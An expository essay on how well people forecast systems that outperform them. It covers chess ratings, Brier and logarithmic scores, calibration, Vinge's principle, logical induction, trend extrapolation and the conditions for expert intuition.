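# Expert forecasts about systems that outperform the experts: the track record

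## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

People often have to forecast the behaviour of something that does a job better than they do. Chess and Go professionals have predicted how programs would fare against the best humans, and cryptographers have estimated when someone with better mathematics or faster machines would break a cipher. More recently, researchers have forecast the scores of AI models on tests that many of those researchers would fail. Some people think nobody can foresee the behaviour of a superior, while others think superiority makes some things easier to foresee. Enough of these forecasts have now come true or failed that we can partly check these views against the results. To do so, we need to establish exactly what each person forecast and how good the forecast was.

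### Three forecasts about one game

Suppose a chess program is playing a human master at a time when no program has yet beaten the world champion. Before the program's next move, a club player in the audience, who is much weaker than the program, writes down three forecasts: the program will move its knight to the centre (25%), it will win the game (60%), and it or a later version will beat the champion in a match within five years (70%).

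The forecast of the knight move is a *choice forecast*, a forecast of a single action, such as the next chess move or the answer to one question. The forecast of a win is a *result forecast*, a forecast of how a contest or task will end, without specifying the actions that lead there. The five-year forecast is a *date forecast*, a forecast of when a system will reach a given level or achieve a given feat.

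These forecasts draw on different knowledge. The spectator can name the move only by seeing roughly what the program will find in the position, but may be able to name the winner just from how both sides have done in the past. The date depends on things outside the game, such as the pace of hardware and how many people are working on chess programs. A person can therefore do well at one kind of forecast and badly at another, and saying that experts "can" or "cannot" predict a stronger system means little without specifying the kind of forecast. The term *Vingean uncertainty* covers one such split, in which the forecaster is unsure which actions a stronger agent will take but confident of their result.

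A *stronger system*, here, is a program, person or organisation that performs a stated task better than the person forecasting it. The task has to be stated because a program that beats everyone in the audience at chess may be unable to play draughts. The comparison is with the forecaster, so the chess program is a stronger system when the club player makes the forecast but, for now, a weaker one when the champion does. *Overtaking* is the point at which a system first performs a task better than the best humans. The spectator's date forecast is a guess at when that will happen in chess.

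### What ratings say about results

Chess has a ready-made tool for result forecasts. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength from which one can compute an expected score against any rated opponent. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, give the usual bands: 1200 to 1800 for regular club players, 2200 to 2500 for masters, and 2500 to somewhat above 2800 for grandmasters up to the world's best. If one player leads another by *d* points, the leader's expected score per game is

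E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose the program in the example is rated 2500, the master 2300, the spectator 1700 and the champion 2800. The program leads the master by 200 points, so E is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), which is 1/1.316, or 0.76. It leads the spectator by 800 points, so E is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or 0.99. It trails the champion by 300 points, so E is 0.15.

An expected score differs from a probability of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A score of 0.76 could come from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in a hundred games, so the spectator's 60% for a win is consistent with the ratings if about a third of such games end in draws. The formula is also an approximation. Regan and colleagues note that weaker players score a few percentage points more than it predicts, which the statistician Mark Glickman attributed to uncertainty in the ratings. Only match results can show how well the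 formula holds at very large rating leads.

The formula uses only the difference in ratings, so the spectator could compute 0.76 without understanding a single move of the game.

### Calibration, sharpness and two scores

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives a program a 60% chance of winning and it loses, 60% may still have been the right number. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. Of the events given a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. *Sharpness* is how far a forecaster's probabilities depart from an uninformative spread over the options. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) note that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the events, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. They propose that forecasters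 aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

The *Brier score* combines both in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

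The measure comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to hedge or game the score, and squaring the error achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30 and stating 50% gives 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and so runs from 0 to 2. For yes/no questions it is exactly double the version used here, which complicates comparisons between old and new scores.

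The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, define it in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. They interpret it as the length of the message needed to communicate the outcome, using the best code that the forecast allows. Each extra bit means that the forecaster gave the outcome half as much probability. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

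| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Bits, event happens | Bits, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The two scores differ most at the extremes. A person who says 99% and is wrong does only a little worse on the Brier score than one who says 90%, but twice as badly in bits. If a forecast of 0% or 100% turns out wrong, the penalty in bits is infinite. Experts who say that a machine will never do something risk this penalty, since "never", taken literally, is a forecast of 0%.

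### Why calibration alone proves little

White has 20 legal first moves in chess. If a chess program is playing White, someone who knows only the rules can give each move a 5% probability. The program plays exactly one of the 20, so events given 5% happen 5% of the time, whichever move it plays. The forecaster is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though the forecast tells us nothing about the program.

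A better player might always be able to narrow the 20 moves to four that include the program's move, and give each of the four a 25% chance. This forecaster is also calibrated, but the logarithmic score distinguishes the two. The uniform forecast has log₂ 20, or 4.3, bits of surprise per move, while the narrowed forecast has log₂ 4, or 2. The 2.3-bit gap reflects a fivefold difference in the probability given to the program's move.

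The difference between the two forecasts is less visible in the Brier score. If each position is treated as 20 yes/no statements, the uniform forecast scores 0.0475 and the narrowed one 0.0375. Both look much better than the 0.25 of a person who always says 50%, but only because any single move is unlikely.

The narrowed forecast gives 0% to 16 legal moves, so its logarithmic score becomes infinitely bad if the program ever plays one of them. Roulston and Smith advise replacing such zeros with small probabilities. Setting aside 4% for the 16 moves together makes the score only slightly worse when the program plays one of the four candidates (2.06 bits instead of 2) and limits it to 8.6 bits when the program plays any other move. Giving one favourite move 25% is also much weaker than always giving the right move 25%. A forecaster who gives a favourite 25%, spreads the rest evenly, and is right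 about the favourite one time in four averages 4.0 bits, which is a third of a bit better than knowing only the rules.

Weather forecasters have long known that someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day can be well calibrated without being useful. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 occasions with four forecasters. One was ideal, one always repeated the long-run distribution, and two issued deliberately distorted forecasts. A standard check of calibration, a histogram of where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, was practically flat for all four, which indicates good calibration. Brier had already warned that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show that forecasts are useful, because one also needs to know how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0 or 1.

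A decomposition of the Brier score makes the trade-off exact. In the form that MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out, with the sign turned so that lower is better, it reads

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability error

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event, and no forecaster can alter it. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Reliability error is the squared gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives White an 80% chance in each of ten decisive games and a 20% chance in each of ten others, and White wins eight of the first ten and two of the second. Uncertainty is 0.25, resolution 0.09, reliability error 0, and the score 0.16. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would have been overconfident by ten points and worsened the score by 0.01,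 to 0.17. Being unable to tell the two groups of games apart would have worsened it by 0.09. Poor resolution is the more worrying failure in forecasts about stronger systems, because a person who doesn't understand the system can still stay calibrated by giving every case a forecast near the overall frequency.

The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. Lu (2025) makes this point about language models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecaster can score 0.09 just by forecasting 10% every time.

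### What a usable record needs

A past forecast counts as evidence only if it is dated before the event, because people can misremember having expected what happened. When the forecaster is an AI model, the answer may also have leaked into its training data or the material it reads. To guard against this, Lu tested only models whose training data ended before the questions opened. For 130 of her 464 questions, she also collected the background news on the day the question opened.

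A forecast needs a clear criterion. "Beat the champion" might mean winning one game or a match, at tournament speed or at five minutes a side, and these could happen years apart. The forecast also needs a stated probability or a date, because "soon" cannot be proved wrong. A year alone is enough to measure how far off the forecast was, but not how sure the forecaster was.

Scoring a forecast also requires a simpler forecast to compare it with. For a choice forecast, this can be equal probabilities for all the options, or the move that a weaker program picks. For a result forecast, it can be the Elo formula. For a date forecast, the natural comparison is *trend extrapolation*, which continues a measured past trend without expert judgement of the case. If chess programs have been gaining 50 points a year, the program in the example closes its 300-point gap in six years, and a spectator who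 says five has added very little to the trend. Simple forecasts like these are harder to beat than they look. In the football tournaments that MacKay's mathematics department ran, about half of the top fifteen to twenty entrants did worse than a forecast of one third each for win, draw and loss.

Many famous forecasts about machines lack at least one of these things. Some are known only from later recollections, others give a year without a probability or name a feat without specifying the conditions, and few come with a rival forecast from the same date. We can still use them to see in which direction people erred, but not to judge whether anyone was calibrated.

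Even a complete record may be too short to separate skill from luck. MacKay calculates that on questions that are close to even, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten points has a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. He won his department's 2010 tournament, which covered 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. He thinks 0.02 would have been convincing, and concludes that he was probably lucky. Choice forecasts can easily number in the hundreds, since a single chess game has dozens of moves. Result forecasts reach that number over a few seasons of play. Date forecasts hardly ever do, because a program overtakes the best humans at chess only once, and even if a hundred experts guess the year, all their guesses are scored against that one outcome.

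## The argument that choices become unpredictable but results do not

The idea that people can foresee a stronger system's results but not its choices began as a problem in writing fiction. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) reports that Vinge, a mathematics professor and science fiction writer, finished "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, while he was still at school, and that it was published in 1966. Vinge later said the "important" story would have been a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. He did once try something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

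An author can say that a character is brilliant and decide that her plan works. But the author also has to write out the plan, and can't write anything they are unable to think of. The author can spend a month working out what the character works out in a second, but this helps only if her brilliance is a matter of speed.

On Vernor Vinge's view, results are as unpredictable as choices. *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes science-fiction writers meeting "an opaque wall across the future" as they tried to extrapolate technology. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed, he recalled telling a panel in 1982 that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". By his analogy, Mark Twain, brought forward in time, would understand our world in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge was still willing to forecast dates, and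 wrote in the 1993 essay that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Some readers thought he had gone too far. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected several of their replies in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that economic rationality would make some behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would at least rule out some futures.

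Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, agreed with Vinge that choices become unpredictable, but not that results do. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. In a given position, he could only guess at the best move, and he would guess the same move for both men. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win.

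The essay compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction but is confident that it will reach the airport. If the friend had lived in another part of the city, every turn might have been different, but the passenger's forecast would have been the same. Unlike the passenger, astronomers predict the planets' positions by running a model forward step by step, so they know the intermediate positions as well as the final one.

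### Why a weaker player cannot name every move

Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, later named the claim about choices "Vinge's Principle". Its article *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. A companion article, *Vingean uncertainty*, adds that they can still be confident about the results.

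The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. A club player who could predict Deep Blue's move in any position could play those moves in a tournament and be at least as strong as Deep Blue. But club players are far weaker, so there must be positions in which they cannot predict its move.

The same reasoning applies to Deep Blue's programmers. They knew the criterion Deep Blue used to choose its moves, but by building a better player than themselves, they lost the ability to predict those moves.

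This argument does not show that Deep Blue will win. The programmers expected it to win because they had designed it to steer towards won positions and had evidence that it was good at reaching them. A weak player can share their confidence without playing any better, because a forecast of the result does not reveal which moves to play. A club player who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could copy those moves and become a champion.

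### Two opponents with the same forecast

Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the club player can forecast its choice by giving a probability for every legal move instead of naming one. Arbital describes a second, hypothetical opponent, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. If the club player gives a knight move 25%, RandomBlue plays it one time in four.

So in any position, the club player's choice forecasts for Deep Blue and RandomBlue are identical, but the result forecasts should be very different. Suppose that in a typical position the player gives 85% to a handful of sensible moves and spreads the other 15% over about 25 moves that look bad. RandomBlue will play a bad-looking move about six times in a 40-move game, and its chance of avoiding them all is roughly 0.15%. The club player should beat it comfortably, because RandomBlue's moves depend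 entirely on the player's own knowledge of chess, and it uses that knowledge less well than the player, who chooses the move that looks best.

A surprising move should worry the club player if Deep Blue plays it, but not if RandomBlue does. Suppose the opponent gives up its queen for no visible reason, a move to which the player had given a 1% probability. If we assume for simplicity that Deep Blue always plays the best move, the player had also given a 1% probability that the sacrifice was best. When Deep Blue plays it, that probability rises to 100%, and the player should expect to lose sooner. RandomBlue chooses its move by a lottery that takes no account of whether the sacrifice works. When RandomBlue plays it, the probability that it was best stays at 1%, and the player can expect an easy win.

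The real Deep Blue made mistakes, so the first figure should be somewhat below 100%. Arbital's version of the argument allows for this by referring only to the machine's own estimates. Deep Blue plays the move that its search rates highest. If the player expected a different move, that move may have been worse than it looked. But the chosen move also had to outscore all the others, so it was probably much better than the player had thought.

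Forecasting different results for Deep Blue and RandomBlue is odd, because identical forecasts for every move should add up to identical forecasts for the game. Suppose that winning depends on finding the only good move at three separate moments, and that the club player gives that move a 60% probability each time. The chance of finding all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%. That is correct for RandomBlue, but the player gives Deep Blue a 95% chance of winning because of its reputation, even though the player's move probabilities for Deep Blue also multiply out to 22%.

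The player's beliefs about Deep Blue therefore contradict each other, and a person can hold both only because they can't work out which sequences of moves win. With 30 legal moves a turn and 40 turns for each side, there are about 10^118 sequences, far too many to check. Given Deep Blue's program, a *logically omniscient* reasoner, who sees every consequence of what they know, would put 100% on the move Deep Blue would make each turn, and RandomBlue would become a copy of Deep Blue. The rest of us do better to trust the 95%, which rests on past results, than a figure built from guesses about moves we don't understand.

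RandomBlue also shows that being well calibrated about an opponent's moves does little to help predict who will win. Over many games, the club player is bound to be well calibrated about RandomBlue's moves, because they are drawn at random using the player's own probabilities. If the player is also well calibrated about Deep Blue's moves, the two calibration records will look equally good, even though the player easily beats RandomBlue and loses nearly every game to Deep Blue.

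### What the argument takes for granted

A reader commenting on Arbital's article asked why a person couldn't work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. In principle a person could, but Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, so someone checking one position a second would need over three years to reproduce one second of its play. Arbital's statement of the principle already allows for this, since it covers only prediction "without machine aid".

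The argument only rules out perfect prediction by a forecaster who, even with all their tools and time, would play worse than the system. A club player with a copy of a chess program and a similar computer can name all its moves in advance without understanding them, as long as the program has no random element. Outside chess too, an expert may count as weaker when forecasting from memory but not when allowed to run the program.

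The argument also fails in domains simple enough for people to have mastered. Yudkowsky (2015), *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. No program can be stronger than that human, so the argument does not apply. Even in this game, the human can be certain of the result and still have to guess the opponent's first move, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides then play correctly. Small parts of chess are like this too, such as positions with only one legal move and endgames that computers have solved completely.

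Yudkowsky also cautions against calling any game closed, because every computer that plays one sits in the wider world, where it might have other ways to win. A novice facing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board but can be confident that it won't knock over the pieces. That confidence comes from knowing the machine's physical limits and requires no knowledge of chess.

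The difference between predicting some moves and predicting all of them matters more for the track record. Yampolskiy presents the copying argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof rules out only predicting every decision, and the journal version, *Unpredictability of AI*, includes the word "All" in its subtitle. Yampolskiy allows that people may still do better than chance.

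A forecaster can fail to predict all of a program's moves and still predict most of them. Someone who is right about 95% of moves has only a 13% chance of predicting 40 in a row, if the errors are independent. The missed moves may also be the ones that decide the game. A club player who predicts 37 of Deep Blue's 40 moves is an excellent forecaster by a simple count, but will lose by playing those predictions if the other three are blunders.

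Some matches also count for more than others. The main principle of Kenneth Regan's talk *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* is that agreeing with a computer on a move that clearly stands out means much less than agreeing on one of many nearly equal moves. Almost any spectator can predict that a program will recapture a queen. A high overall success rate may therefore come mostly from easy positions and be weak evidence that the forecaster understands the program.

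The argument includes no estimate of how far short of perfect a weaker forecaster must fall. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but he reports no measurements to support this. How often grandmasters pick the same move as a far stronger program such as AlphaZero can only be learned by counting. Inferring strength from surprise is also unsafe, since RandomBlue surprises its opponents too. Yudkowsky notes that a program may also surprise people by searching parts of a problem that they find hard to think about, while being less competent than they are overall.

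The other half of the argument, confidence in the result, depends on knowledge the forecaster may not have. The airport passenger must know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. If the friend secretly wants the passenger to stay another week, skilful driving makes a missed flight more likely. The goal is usually obvious in a chess match, but elsewhere the forecaster may have to infer it. Arbital suggests looking at the results of the agent's earlier actions and expecting similar ones. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast an ordinary extrapolation from past behaviour.

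The forecaster also has to know that the system is superior, and people mostly learn this from results. Saying that an established chess program "will win because it is stronger" is close to saying that it will win because it has been winning. Before a program's first serious match, experts have no such record and must judge its strength some other way. Even an excellent record may not predict the result against a particular opponent. Go programs of superhuman strength have lost to weaker players who had found a flaw in their play. Vingean uncertainty describes well how a forecaster should think once they know which side is stronger and what its goal is, but it does not help them find out either.

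### Calibration against an opponent who knows the forecast

A weaker player who can't predict every move may still be able to give calibrated probabilities. Giving all legal moves equal probability achieves this trivially. Mathematicians have set a much harder requirement, that a method stay calibrated on every possible sequence of events, including one an opponent chooses to make the forecaster look bad. Deep Blue did not respond to spectators' expectations, but a poker player or code-maker might, and a stronger opponent may be able to work out a weaker one's forecasts.

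The statisticians Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that no deterministic method can meet this demand. A deterministic method always gives the same forecast after the same history, so an opponent who knows the method can calculate the next forecast. Suppose the method forecasts whether the opponent will bluff, and the opponent bluffs whenever the forecast is below 50% and plays honestly otherwise. Bluffs therefore follow every forecast below 50% and no others, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, however long the record.

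Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but must choose the next event before seeing the forecaster's random draw. Under those conditions, the forecaster can come as close to calibration as they like in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

A simple bookkeeping method shows how this is possible. The forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, and keeps a tally of whether events given each value have happened too often or too seldom. Events can't happen less than 0% of the time or more than 100%, so somewhere on the scale is either a value with no accumulated error or a pair of neighbours, say 40% and 50%, where the lower forecast has proved too low and the higher one too high. The forecaster uses a value with no error if there is one, and otherwise chooses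 between the two neighbours at random, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error.

If the event happens, it adds to the error at 40% if the forecaster drew 40%, but reduces the error at 50% if the forecaster drew 50%. If the event does not happen, the effects reverse. With the right weights, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel whichever outcome the opponent chooses, and a finer scale makes the remaining error smaller.

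This guarantee doesn't require the forecaster to understand the opponent, because the forecaster uses only their own record and never looks at the cards or the chessboard. If the opponent bluffs on every second hand, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, although anyone who notices the pattern can predict every bluff. A calibrated record against a superior opponent is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster has any insight into that opponent, even when the opponent was trying to spoil the record.

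### Probabilities for computations too long to run

The club player's uncertainty about Deep Blue differs from uncertainty about a coin toss because the program and the position already determine the next move. The player just can't carry out the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this *logical uncertainty* and gives the example of a computer that outputs whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Thinking for longer can settle the answer without observing the outside world.

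Ordinary probability theory does not allow such doubts. If the digit is a 7, the statement that it is a 7 follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a person to be at least as sure of a consequence as of what implies it, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who can't do the calculation and says 10% because there are ten digits breaks these laws, even though 10% is a sensible answer.

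Garrabrant and colleagues replace those rules with a test based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability is the share's price, so a probability of 30% lets anyone buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems one by one. The reasoner passes the test if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficiently computable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that passes a *logical inductor*, and they construct an algorithm for one. Roughly, the algorithm combines more and more possible traders into one and each day looks for prices at which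 that combined trader has nothing to gain by trading.

The market makes persistent miscalibration impossible. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, but only one in ten turns out to be true. A trader who sells a share in each statement collects 30 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, for a profit of 20 cents a share. If this continued forever, the trader's total profit would grow without limit, so a reasoner that passes the test has to stop offering that price. As long as no efficient method predicts the digits, the price settles at about 10 cents.

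Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen desirable properties for a reasoner of this kind. Their algorithm satisfies the first twelve, including calibration. They designed it to meet only two, that it be computable and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and the other ten follow. This is the best formal support for the idea that a limited reasoner can hold sound beliefs about a computation it can't complete, as anyone must who predicts a stronger program's behavior from its code.

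Logical induction also requires more than calibration. If the statements in a sequence were alternately true and false, a reasoner who gave each one a 50% probability would be calibrated, but a trader who spotted the pattern would get rich betting against those odds. A logical inductor must eventually learn any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. Where no efficient method finds a pattern, it remains uncertain. For a digit of π, for example, it never gets beyond a 10% probability for any value. The theory does not show how much of a chess program's play an efficient method could predict.

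The theory also gives no time by which the learning will have happened. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their properties hold only in the limit or with "poor convergence bounds", and they describe the algorithm as "ultimately impractical". A logical inductor could give absurd prices for any number of early statements and still pass the test. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, has since tried a different approach, described in *Research update*, which looks for estimators that are accurate on average over a specified distribution of mathematical expressions. To apply such an estimator to a new problem, someone has to specify which distribution the problem comes from.

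Foster and Vohra's result is also about the long run, and human forecasters rarely make enough forecasts to reach it. MacKay calculates that even a hundred forecasts can be too few to separate skill from luck, and a theorem about what happens after infinitely many forecasts can't solve that problem.

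## Three rival views on what experts can foresee

Views on what a few decades of forecasting show about experts' foresight fall roughly into three camps. One trusts measured trends more than anyone's understanding. Another trusts expert judgment, but only under conditions that tend to disappear when systems overtake the experts. The third doubts that we can learn much about more general systems from the records on games and ciphers.

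### The case for following the curve

Suppose the best chess program's rating has risen by 50 points a year for fifteen years. A forecaster can extend that line past the world champion's 2800 without knowing how a program rated 2900 would play. The rating is based on results against other players, and it means the same thing above the champion's level as below it.

Extending a trend only works if progress is regular. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a cost falls by a fixed average amount each year, plus a random shock. They made forecasts using only the data available at past dates, then compared them with the actual costs. After rescaling, the errors for many technologies and time spans followed the same distribution, so a forecaster can estimate in advance how wrong a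 forecast is likely to be.

The arithmetic is simplest if the shocks are independent. With *m* years of data and yearly shocks of typical size *s*, the variance of the error *t* years ahead is

s² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks adding up and the second from misjudging the average rate. For a cost that falls 10% a year with shocks of about 15%, forecast from 20 years of data, the typical error one year ahead is about 15%. Ten years ahead, it is 0.15 × √15, or 0.58 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 1.8 in either direction. This error equals five or six years of average progress, so even a trend that holds gives only a rough date for when the cost will reach a given level.

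Costs have no human level, so these data can't show whether ability keeps improving smoothly past that level. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and gave reasons to expect such experts to foresee progress. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, they argued, but long-term progress in areas such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular", for which they cite Farmer and Lafond. AI performance in game-playing and computer vision had also followed regular trends. Experts could use those trends, and combining many forecasts would cancel some individual errors. This argument supports experts who look at the data, but gives little support to their unaided hunches.

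Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defends trend extrapolation in *AI in 2030*. It argues that growth in computing power drives AI progress, and that forecasters of computing power, investment, data and electricity should start by looking at recent growth, investigating its causes and assuming that it will continue. According to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, this has been "a strong baseline" over the past decade. On current trends, the computing clusters that train leading models would cost over $100 billion by 2030, and one training run could use as much computation as the largest AI cluster of 2020 could have done in 3,000 years. A forecaster who relied on a sense of what is plausible would probably lower these figures, which defenders of extrapolation think has usually been a mistake.

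A trend in computing power still has to be turned into a forecast of what systems can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attempts this by placing models on one scale of capability, even when they have taken different tests. This helps because a single test can't distinguish models that all fail it or all pass it. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and simple extrapolation gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper acknowledges that the method ignores what drives the trend. Progress might slow, or AI might speed up AI research. We also can't tell from a score of 4.4 which jobs such a model could do. Deciding which score corresponds to which feat still requires expert judgement.

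METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace recently. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers the trend flawed but still "the best individual piece of evidence" on when AI will automate coding. Models could do week-long projects by the late 2020s if the longer trend holds, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster one does. The curve alone doesn't show which trend will continue, so the forecaster has to choose.

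Extrapolation also has trouble with tasks that systems can't yet do at all, because scores of zero show no trend to extend. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* concedes that the method is often more reliable for tasks on which AI already has some minimal competence. For the rest, it recommends other arguments, such as reasoning from how human abilities evolved. A forecaster who only extrapolates from present performance should expect to underestimate future progress badly.

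### What experts need in order to learn

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure, while Kahneman had documented the errors of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they both concluded that intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

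Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition is recognition. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They had seen enough sick infants to recognise the signs. But when the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-range political forecasts for years, he found that they did no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the experts failed because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

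Experts can't tell from how confident they feel whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain.

People can also be skilled at one task but not at a closely related one. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Expertise in a system is likewise different from expertise in forecasting its future. A chess grandmaster has had feedback on thousands of positions, but almost none on predictions of when programs will reach a given strength. An AI researcher may get an experiment's result within days, while a forecast about human-level AI can take decades to resolve.

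Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied this reasoning to dates for human-level AI. They compared the task with a list of features that help or hinder experts, and found only one clearly in its favour, that people expect some errors. Most forecasters would get no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished *grind*, where enough work and money will bring success, from *insight*, where someone must have a new idea. Managers can estimate how long a video game will take to make, even though it involves creative work, but mathematicians seldom guess when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters who say AI will arrive once computers reach a certain speed assume that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala found that they often failed to defend that assumption.

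Armstrong and Sotala's best-known evidence is weaker than it looks. From 95 dated predictions, they concluded that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it showed whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, yet Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding ten years later. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they don't show that expertise makes no difference.

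The survey by Grace and colleagues gives better grounds for doubting expert dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The questions are logically similar, so at least one answer must be far off. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected the first milestone in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74, while seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. If experience had taught these researchers to recognize the same reliable cues, their answers should have depended less on the question's wording and on where they had studied.

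Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why forecasting a machine's behavior could become harder once it outperforms its judges, though they were not writing about such machines. While a grandmaster is stronger than a program, he can check its moves against his own analysis and learn what kinds of mistakes it makes. Once the program is stronger, he can't easily tell a blunder from a deep idea, so he loses an important source of feedback. He may also no longer see the regularities in its play, because they depend on consequences he can't calculate. If developers replace it every year, what he has learned about the old version may no longer apply.

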